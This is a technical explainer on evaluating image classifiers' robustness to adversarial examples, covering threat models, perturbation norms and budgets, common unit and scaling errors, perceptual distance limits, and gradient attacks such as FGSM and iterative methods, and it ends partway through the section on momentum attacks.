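# Robustness evaluation pipelines for image classifiers: attacks, perturbation budgets, post-processing and scores

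## What a robustness evaluation measures and the stages it runs through

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "letter" for scanned documents. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label from the pixel values and return the label with the highest score. Developers usually judge classifiers by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images labeled correctly. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier return a wrong label. A robustness evaluation attacks the classifier by altering test images in this way, within a stated limit. Its main result is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

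The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that such alterations lower accuracy far more than random noise does. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made handwritten digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Many defences followed, and better attacks broke most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more, although nearly all of those had been tested against adaptive attacks, meaning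 attacks designed for the particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Notation and threat model

An image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, with one change per pixel value, to produce the altered image x + δ. Post-processing, written g, is any transformation applied to the altered image before it reaches the network f, such as grey-scale conversion or JPEG compression. Many papers call this step preprocessing because it comes before the network, but here it is called post-processing because it comes after the attack. The complete classifier returns the label f(g(x + δ)). If there is no post-processing, g returns its input unchanged.

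A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that f(g(x + δ)) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so that f(g(x + δ)) = t. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are harder in principle. Tramèr and colleagues point out that papers proposing attacks therefore mostly report targeted results, which are stronger evidence that an attack works, while papers proposing defences mostly report untargeted results, which are stronger evidence that a defence works. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs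 with many dog breeds among its classes, Athalye and colleagues used random targets because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. Repeating a targeted search for each wrong label sometimes finds an error that a single untargeted search misses.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and its gradients, which show how the classifier's error responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker knows less. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) distinguish black-box attackers who can query the model and read its scores, those who can read only the final label, and those who cannot query it at all and instead craft their images on a substitute network. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

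Evaluators normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, including g. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. It still allows the defender to keep small secrets that are easy to replace and that queries cannot reveal, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image. Carlini and colleagues give a fixed random vector added to the network's output as an example of a bad secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

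The attacker's main power is to change pixels, up to a perturbation budget ε. A norm measures the size of the change δ, and under the most common norm, no pixel value may move by more than ε. The limit has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. With no limit, an attacker could replace an image of an invoice with one of a letter, and "letter" would then be the correct label.

This is a narrow picture of an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* criticises defence papers for mostly studying "abstract, toy games" with no specific security concern behind them. Carlini and colleagues concede that small norm-bounded changes match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right, but a high score still doesn't show how the model would handle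 a rotated image or a photograph of a printout.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Let Δ(x) be the set of perturbations that the threat model allows for image x. For N test images, the quantity an evaluation tries to estimate is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(g(x_i+\delta)) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta(x_i)\,\},$$

the share of images for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, images that the classifier gets wrong from the start count as failures.

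Nobody can compute R by trying every altered version of an image. A colour image of 240 by 240 pixels holds 172,800 values. If each can change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, there are up to 5 to the power 172,800 altered versions, a number with about 120,000 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Random trials can't replace an exhaustive search because they are likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

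So evaluators search for errors with an attack. If the attack finds one, that settles the matter for that image. If it finds none, then either there is no harmful perturbation or the attack missed it, and the failed search cannot tell the evaluator which. The images that survive an attack A therefore include all the truly robust ones plus every image on which A missed something. Writing R_A for the share that survive,

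$$R \;\le\; R_A .$$

For the images tested, measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true value, provided that the attack stays within the threat model. Adding a second attack, and counting an image as failed if either attack succeeds, can lower the figure but never raise it. Methods that prove robustness give lower bounds on R, but these bounds are often well below the true value.

Testing on more images does not reduce the error caused by a weak attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this error with that of ordinary test loss, which is unbiased, so a sample may come out too high or too low and a larger sample narrows the error. A weak attack makes every sample overstate robustness. The size of the overstatement varied when they attacked published defences with stronger methods. Accuracy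 under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for one defence on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 75% to 0% for one on ImageNet, while a third model, which its developers had trained on adversarial examples, stayed close to its earlier 47%.

The choice of attack can also change which of two models looks better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for two attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255. One is projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps (100 in this paper). The other is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

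| Model | Clean accuracy | After 100 gradient steps | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2024Data_WRN_50_2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| Debenedetti2022Light_XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |

The first model leads by 2.4 points under the weaker attack and trails by 0.7 under the stronger one. The 0.7-point gap is seven images, so I would not read much into the new ranking, but much of the earlier lead clearly came from the choice of attack.

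Papers use "robust accuracy" for both R and R_A. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines it in terms of any perturbation of size at most ε, which is R. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives the older usage, accuracy under one particular gradient attack, which is an R_A. Below, "robust accuracy" means the measured figure, R_A, and "true robust accuracy" means R.

### The stages in order

An evaluation begins with a labelled test set. The evaluator usually takes a sample from it because attacks are slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to evaluate a single CIFAR-10 model, and for ImageNet they used a fixed random subset of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023) drew 1,000 scanned pages from a test set of 40,000, with 54 to 68 pages for each of 16 document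 types. This stage produces a list of pairs, each consisting of an image x and its label y.

Next, the evaluator has to decide which processing steps count as part of the model. Software usually processes an image before a deployed classifier's network receives it. It may decode the file, resize it, compress it and normalise it (subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation), and each step can come before or after the attack. If resizing comes before the attack, the attacker alters the small image that the network will receive; if it comes after, the attacker alters the full-size upload and resizing is part of g. Croce and colleagues treat resizing and cropping as design choices, like the network's architecture, and let each ImageNet model keep its own. They apply the same ε whatever the resulting resolution, and acknowledge that the attacks are therefore not fully comparable across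 models.

Normalisation is best kept inside f, with ε measured on the original pixel scale. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 turns a pixel change of 0.03 into 0.12, so an evaluator who applies ε = 0.03 to the normalised values allows only a quarter of the intended change.

Whether compression and similar steps count as part of the system under test can decide the result. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single such step made black-box attacks up to seven times less effective. They then worked out the step from a few hundred queries, built it into the attack, and recovered the full effect. *MissClick* (2026) reports a similar drop for models that locate the place to click in a screenshot. JPEG compression cut untargeted attack success on one of them from 75.07% to below 21%. The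 attack did not account for the compression, so the paper does not claim robustness against one that does. The added step may also introduce a weakness, since *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes attacks that exploit the scaling algorithm together with the network. The sensible default is to give the attack access to the full defence from end to end, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, so that f and g are tested together.

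Once the boundary is fixed, the unaltered images are run through g and f to measure clean accuracy. This step shows how much accuracy a defence loses before any attack. In the document study, adding JPEG compression lowered one network's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 86.8%. *VanillaBench* (2026) argues that papers report clean and robust accuracy for the defended model but almost always omit an undefended one, so readers cannot see how much accuracy the defence lost. Clean accuracy can also change with the software. Croce and colleagues saw it shift by up to 0.16 percentage points between library versions, or eight images in 5,000, and suspected the resizing code.

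The attack then takes x, y and the access the threat model allows, and returns a candidate x + δ. It typically tries many candidates before returning one, and a query budget caps the number of passes through the model. An adaptive attack runs these candidates through g as well as f.

The evaluator checks that a candidate is valid before counting it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) requires that the candidate be misclassified, lie at a distance of at most ε from x, and have pixel values inside the permitted range. If a bug lets the attack exceed ε, it may "break" images that are truly robust, and the measured robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound on the true value. The distance check belongs before post-processing such as JPEG compression, because ε limits only the attacker's changes.

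The valid image then passes through g, and f returns a label. The evaluator compares that label with y, repeats this for every image, and reports the share still correct as the robust accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at ε = 4/255 gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. The 10% of images that fail might need a perturbation as large as ε or only a small fraction of it.

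### One image through the stages

In this invented example, the image is a scanned invoice with pixel values on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and ε = 8 levels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Post-processing g averages the three, rounds the average to a whole number and replaces all three with the result. The first attack searches using the network f alone, without g. The table tracks two pixels, one grey and one nearly white, along with the network's score for "invoice".

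| Stage | Grey pixel | Near-white pixel | Score for "invoice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image x | (200, 200, 200) | (252, 252, 252) | 0.91 |
| Candidate from the attack | (208, 192, 208) | (260, 244, 260) | not computed |
| After the validity check | (208, 192, 208) | (255, 244, 255) | 0.22, if sent straight to f |
| After post-processing g | (203, 203, 203) | (251, 251, 251) | 0.64 |

The unaltered page is already grey, so g leaves it unchanged and the classifier labels it correctly. The attack then moves every value by the full 8 levels. Two values of the near-white pixel exceed 255, so the check clips them to that limit. The network would label the altered page "letter" if it received it directly. But averaging cancels most of the change, leaving the grey pixel 3 levels from its original value and the near-white pixel only 1. The final label is "invoice", so the page counts as a survivor.

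A second attack includes g in its search. It moves all three values of a pixel in the same direction, such as from (200, 200, 200) to (192, 192, 192), and averaging preserves that change. The score for "invoice" drops to 0.31, the score for "letter" is 0.60, and the page counts as an error at the same ε.

Suppose the classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 sampled pages correctly before any attack, and 640 of those are still labeled correctly under the first attack. The evaluator would report a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 64%. If only 210 are labeled correctly under both attacks, true robust accuracy on these pages is at most 21%, and at least 43 of the 64 points came from the first attack's failure to account for g.

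## Setting the perturbation budget

A perturbation budget consists of a norm, which determines what kind of change the attacker can make, and a number ε, which limits the size of that change.

### Four ways to measure a change

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the general formula. For a change δ to an image with n values,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Robustness papers use four versions:

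- L0 counts the values that change (the formula doesn't cover this case, but the name has stuck).
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

Take a grey image of two by two pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). These three changes all have the same L1 size:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
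|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

An L∞ limit of 0.1 permits only the last change, and an L0 limit of one pixel permits only the first. Under L∞, the attacker can alter every pixel a little, and altering one doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Under L2, all pixels share one budget, and because changes are squared, a big change to a single pixel uses a disproportionate amount of it. L1 also has a shared budget, but each change uses it in proportion to its size, so an L1 attacker does best by concentrating on the few pixels that affect the classifier most. An L0 attacker can turn a handful of pixels from white to black but must leave the rest alone. For colour images, evaluators should specify whether an L0 limit counts pixels or colour values, because one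 pixel holds three values.

### Where the customary values come from

*Adversarial Frontiers* lists the reference values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last two columns below convert them into brightness levels, where one level is 1/255 of the range, for 224×224 ImageNet images.

| Dataset | Limit | Spread evenly over all values | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 8 levels each | 8 levels |
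| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 2.3 levels each | one value by half the range |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 12 | 1.0 level each | 12 values by the full range |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 4 levels each | 4 levels |
| ImageNet | L2 3.0 | 2.0 levels each | 9 values by the full range |
| ImageNet | L1 40 | 0.07 levels each | 40 values by the full range |

L0 has no established benchmark.

The first work on adversarial examples measured changes with L2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the case for L∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than one level, so a classifier should not react to changes that small. Strictly, this argument supports an ε below one level, not eight. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, arguing that the images are almost purely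 black and white, so people can still read them easily after changes of that size.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives another reason to prefer L∞. Under the other norms, an image of a different digit can be closer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit. In MNIST, one 7 and one 9 are 19.9 apart in L1, but their L∞ distance is 0.996, nearly the maximum. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable but has an L1 size of 196. An L1 limit large enough to allow that noise would also let an attacker turn the 7 into the 9. Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 do better on other examples.

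The usual values of ε became standard through use. Dong and colleagues listed the ε each defence in their 2019 benchmark was built for. On CIFAR-10, two well-known training methods used 8/255, while a method with provable guarantees used 2/255. On ImageNet, three defences used 16/255, four times today's usual ε. RobustBench then fixed 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues describe these as values from the literature, small enough that the correct label should not change. *Adversarial Frontiers* calls evaluation at any single ε arbitrary.

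Shared perturbation budgets let readers compare papers, but researchers chose them to suit photographs. A black-and-white scan is more like an MNIST image, in that a person could probably still read it after a change much larger than 8/255.

### Converting between norms and image sizes

If every one of n values changes by ε, the L∞ size is ε, the L2 length is ε√n and the L1 size is εn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 at every value has an L2 length of

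$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.0314\times 55.4\approx 1.74.$$

Changing each of an image's n values by ε produces a perturbation with an L2 length of ε√n. For a 32 × 32 × 3 image, a change of 8/255 everywhere, the customary L∞ limit, has an L2 length of about 1.74, three and a half times the customary L2 limit of 0.5. But under that L2 limit an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times the L∞ limit, so neither budget contains the other. For a 224 × 224 × 3 image, a change of 4/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the customary L2 limit of 3.0.

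Scores under different norms are not directly comparable. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, its best CIFAR-10 model under L2 had a robust accuracy of 82.3%, and its best under L∞ had 66.6%. A larger L2 limit would have lowered the first figure, so the gap doesn't mean that L2 attackers are weaker in general.

An alternative is to match limits by how visible the changes are. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed people a photograph and an attacked copy, for one second each with a short blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. People called 11% of pairs different at an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 12% at an L2 limit of about 4.7. Although the attacks were about equally visible, networks trained against the L∞ attack misclassified 44.3% of images under that attack, while networks trained against the L2 attack misclassified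 59.0% under theirs.

Image size can also affect how strict a budget is. Suppose we double an attacked image's width and height by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels. The image and the perturbation look the same, and the perturbation's L∞ size doesn't change, but its L2 size doubles and its L1 and L0 sizes quadruple. Under a fixed L2 limit, an attacker can therefore apply the same pattern to the larger image at only half the strength.

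If each pixel is enlarged into a 2×2 block and the L∞ limit stays fixed, the attacker can still use the original pattern at full strength and can also use finer ones. A classifier that begins by averaging each block back to one pixel gives the attacker no advantage, because the average of four changes within ε is also within ε. If the classifier uses the fine detail, the attacker has more ways to change the output. Goodfellow and colleagues showed why with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the input values. If there are n values and the weights have average magnitude m, an L∞ attacker can shift the output by εmn. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that is about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 for a 224-pixel one. Real networks usually have smaller weights when they have more inputs, so the actual gap should be narrower.

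RobustBench justifies using the same ε for all ImageNet resolutions by noting that L∞ limits each pixel value separately. Every model is then tested under the same limit, but this does not make the test equally difficult at every resolution.

### Errors of units and range

An ε is meaningful only on a stated pixel scale, and scale mistakes are easy to make because the code still runs. In each row below, the evaluator intended a limit of eight levels.

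| What the code does | Actual limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Applies 8/255 to pixels on a 0–255 scale | 0.03 levels | About equal to clean accuracy |
| Applies 8/255 after dividing pixels by 0.25 | 2 levels | Too high |
| Applies 8/255 to pixels on a −1 to 1 scale | 4 levels | Too high |
| Writes 8/255 as 0.031 | 7.9 levels | Slightly too high |
| Applies 8 to pixels on a 0–1 scale | No limit | Near zero |

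Rounding a budget of 8/255 to 0.031 limits changes to about 7.9 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale. This makes little difference to an attack that uses fractional values, but if the attacked image must consist of whole levels, the largest allowed change is seven, an eighth less than intended. Rounding up to 0.0314 sets the limit just above 8/255, so a strict check against 8/255 may reject successful attacks.

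Normalisation, which is part of f, changes both the perturbation limit and the valid range of pixel values. A common ImageNet recipe subtracts a mean from each colour and divides red, green and blue by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A limit of 4/255 then becomes 0.0685, 0.0700 and 0.0697, so no single number is right for all three. Subtracting the mean does not affect the size of a perturbation, but it shifts the valid range. With a mean of 0.485, red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25 after normalisation. An attack library that clips them to [0, 1] raises every original red level below 124 to 124 and lowers every level above 182 to 182. The classifier may then fail because clipping damaged the image rather than because of the attack.

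Budgets in older papers also need to be read with their pixel scale in mind. In an ImageNet example, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which was one brightness level after their network's conversion of the pixels but would be almost two levels on a 0 to 1 scale. Their CIFAR-10 figure of 0.1 applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues state their L2 limits on the 0 to 255 scale, where a limit of 4.7 on the 0 to 1 scale becomes 1,200.

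Clipping on the correct scale keeps the image valid. Under L∞, each altered value must lie between max(0, x − ε) and min(1, x + ε), where x is the original value. Clipping never increases the size of a change, because the original value was already inside the valid range. Under L2 and L1, it can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose two pixels have values of 1.0 and 0.5, the L2 limit is 0.5, and the proposed changes are +0.3 and +0.4. Clipping cancels the first change and leaves a perturbation of length 0.4, although the second pixel could have been raised by the full 0.5. The L1 attack in *Adversarial Frontiers* avoids this by enforcing the L1 limit and the pixel range together.

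An evaluator can quickly check for most of these errors by undoing all scaling, subtracting the original image from the attacked one, and printing the largest absolute difference in pixel levels. For an L∞ attack at 8/255, the result should be 8 or very slightly less.

### Floor and ceiling effects

If ε is too small, every model's robust accuracy stays close to its clean accuracy (a ceiling effect), and if ε is too large, every model's robust accuracy falls to nearly zero (a floor effect). Both effects hide real differences between models.

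The customary perturbation budgets reduce the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to near zero. On RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network with normal training had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at an L2 budget of 0.5. These budgets suit models trained on adversarial examples.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 ImageNet classifiers, few of them adversarially trained, on nine qualities including robustness. Hesse and colleagues measured robustness with two fairly weak attacks at ε = 8/255, one taking a single gradient step and the other taking ten. They divided the accuracy under each attack by clean accuracy and used the geometric mean of the two ratios as the robustness score. They also tried AutoAttack, but found its success rate too high for this comparison because nearly all models without adversarial training scored below 0.1. With AutoAttack,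 the mean score fell from 0.2 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The adversarially trained models scored 0.6 to 0.7, around 20 standard deviations above the mean, and took the top five places in the study's combined quality ranking. The paper also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

The weaker protocol spreads the scores out, but it can make resistance to a weak attack look like robustness. Models trained with a long recipe called A1 scored 0.47 under it, against 0.12 for the ordinary versions and 0.52 for adversarially trained models in a separate comparison. Those scores make long training look almost as good as adversarial training, but under AutoAttack the A1 models scored 0.05 and the ordinary versions 0.03. Fine-tuning self-supervised models raised their score from 0.16 to 0.24 under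 the weaker protocol but produced no gain under AutoAttack. Across all models, the rank correlation between the two protocols was 0.64.

The two protocols probably also used different perturbation limits (ε). Adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack (0.68) than under the weaker attacks (0.52), which would be very odd if ε were the same. A smaller ε for AutoAttack, such as RobustBench's usual 4/255, would explain the higher score.

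If every model's robust accuracy is near zero, it is better to keep the strong attack and lower ε, say to 1/255, until the scores spread out than to weaken the attack. Measured robust accuracy then stays close to its true value, and the result describes robustness to smaller perturbations. The ranking of the models can change with ε, so several values are worth testing.

### Limits other than norms

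Attackers often want a change that nobody will notice, but the norm of a perturbation is a poor measure of how noticeable it is. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

Two images can look alike even when the distance between their pixel values is large. People barely notice a slight rotation or shift, but it changes almost every pixel. In two CIFAR-10 examples, such a movement made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The L2 distances were at least 15.83, more than 30 times the customary limit, and at least one value in each image changed by 0.87 of the full range.

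To show that a small norm isn't sufficient either, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. One group saw originals, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered by a similar or equal distance to mislead people as well as the network.

| Limit | Originals labelled correctly | Ordinary adversarial examples | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
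| L0, about 4.5–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is striking because changing about 35 well-chosen pixels is enough to turn one digit into another. The other two rows are less relevant to current practice because their limits are larger than usual. The L2 limit of 6 is 12 times the customary one, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might not fool people.

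The visibility study by Laidlaw and colleagues covers the L∞ values in use today. People called 7% of image pairs different at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. So on photographs of this kind, 4/255 is close to unnoticeable but 8/255 is not. These figures are not evidence that 8/255 alters what a picture shows, because people can notice changes much smaller than those that would make them assign a different label.

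Norms also treat all pixels alike, while people pay more attention to edges and prominent objects, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. Perceptual distances try to account for such differences. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares two images inside a neural network. It runs both through the network, rescales the internal activations at every layer so that no layer dominates, joins them into one long list φ(x), and takes the L2 distance between the lists:

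$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

The attacker may make any change whose distance d from the original image is at most the budget ε. When d was computed using AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change. The correlation was weaker for the L2 norm.

Another approach is to test a model against types of perturbation not used in its training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of such attacks for ImageNet and found that existing defences gave little protection against them. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks against one type of attack each and measured how far their robustness carried over to other types, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks included altering the frequency components that JPEG stores,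 shifting pixels slightly, and recolouring the image.

| Attack in the test | People who noticed | Trained on L∞ | Trained on L2 | Trained on LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 4/255 | 11% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 4.7 | 12% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG components | 16% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Shifted pixels | 17% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Any of the five | – | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |

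The network trained on L∞ has the best score in the first row, but it fails on nearly every image when the attacker can choose among five methods. This is strong evidence that an L∞ score does not measure general robustness.

The argument for keeping norms is that anyone with the original and altered images can check, in a few lines of code, whether the attacker stayed within the limit. Perceptual distances are less dependable. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes a search that pulls an image toward a completely different picture while keeping it as close to the original, by LPIPS, as a slightly noisy copy would be. The result looks plainly different to people. SSIM, an older measure, has similar faults. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.95 out of 1 between two portraits with different faces, but only 0.36 between an image of a horse and a slightly shifted copy.

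Attacks are also harder to run properly under a perceptual limit. Whenever a step takes the image outside the limit, the attack has to project it back, and for LPIPS it can do so only approximately. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two projection methods in one of their attacks, and the same network's accuracy was 45.2% with one and 28.7% with the other. Under L∞, the projection is exact and takes one line of code.

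Croce and colleagues note that norm-bounded attacks can be realistic when someone submits an image in digital form. An uploaded scan is one example. When someone photographs a page or feeds it crookedly through a scanner, a limit on rotation or shift is more realistic, and it is as easy to check as a norm if the evaluator states it in degrees or pixels.

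## Gradient attacks at a fixed budget, and AutoAttack

Once an evaluator has fixed the norm and ε, a white-box attack has to find an image within that limit that the classifier gets wrong. The label itself gives the attack little to work with. It stays "invoice" across nearly all small changes and then jumps to "letter", so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks therefore maximise a loss, a number that changes smoothly with the pixels and grows as the classifier approaches an error:

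$$\max_{\delta}\; L(z(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ 0\le x+\delta\le 1 .$$

Here z is the list of scores, called logits, that the complete classifier, including any post-processing, computes for the labels. Gradient attacks differ mainly in which loss they try to maximize and how.

### One step, exact for a linear classifier

The first attack on neural networks relied on a search that *Adversarial Examples* calls time-consuming and impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

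$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(z(x),y)\big).$$

The attack computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

For a linear classifier with two labels, no other change within ε does more damage. Call the labels +1 and −1, and let the classifier return the sign of w·x + b. Its margin, m = y(w·x + b), is positive when the label is right. A change δ adds y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …) to the margin. Each term in that sum can be as low as −ε|wᵢ|, which happens when δᵢ = −εy·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the lowest possible terms gives

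$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} m(x+\delta) \;=\; m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 ,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The usual loss for such a classifier is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is −yw/(1 + eᵐ). The sign of that gradient is −y·sign(w), so FGSM makes exactly the change that minimises the margin, provided no pixel hits the end of its range.

For example, a linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.75, and an image with three pixels, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), has the correct label +1. The margin is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.30. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The altered image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), has a margin of 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.05, so the classifier returns the wrong label. The margin has fallen by 0.35, which is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5).

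There are eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 0.1, and only this one causes an error. The next best lowers the margin by only 0.25, which isn't enough. Random noise of the same size would fail seven times out of eight. With thousands of pixels it would fail almost always, because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the margin would mostly cancel out.

Taking the sign of the gradient also matters. If an attack follows the raw gradient and scales it until the largest change is 0.1, the changes are (−0.1, +0.05, −0.025). These lower the margin by only 0.2625, and the label doesn't change, because two of the pixels move by less than the 0.1 allowed. Under an L2 limit, the raw gradient is the better direction and lowers the margin by ε times the L2 length of w.

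Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The method also worked on neural networks, which often behave almost linearly over short distances. At the same ε, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the digits. Training that network on FGSM examples cut its error rate to 17.9%, while training on digits with a random change of ±ε to each pixel cut it only to 86.2%.

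With more than two labels, one step is no longer exact even for a linear classifier. Each wrong label t has its own best change, which lowers the gap between the correct label and t by ε times the L1 norm of the difference between their weights. A single gradient blends these changes. To find the worst case, an attacker has to target each wrong label in turn. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack do this for nine of them.

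### Many small steps

FGSM can also overshoot. Suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the margin from 0.3 by 0.1 per level for five levels, to −0.2, and then raises it at the same rate. With ε = 8 levels, FGSM jumps straight to 8, where the margin is +0.1 and the label is correct. An attack that moves two levels at a time finds the error on its second step, where the margin is −0.1.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with turning FGSM into an iterative attack, usually called the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts from the original image and repeats

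$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(z(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the limit to the nearest point inside it. Under L∞, it simply clips each value. Under L2, the attack steps along the gradient divided by its length, and if the total change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to ε. A targeted version computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and steps downhill instead of up.

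The momentum iterative method (MIM) keeps a running total of past gradients:

$$G^{(k+1)}=\mu\,G^{(k)}+\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1},\qquad x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(G^{(k+1)})\big).$$

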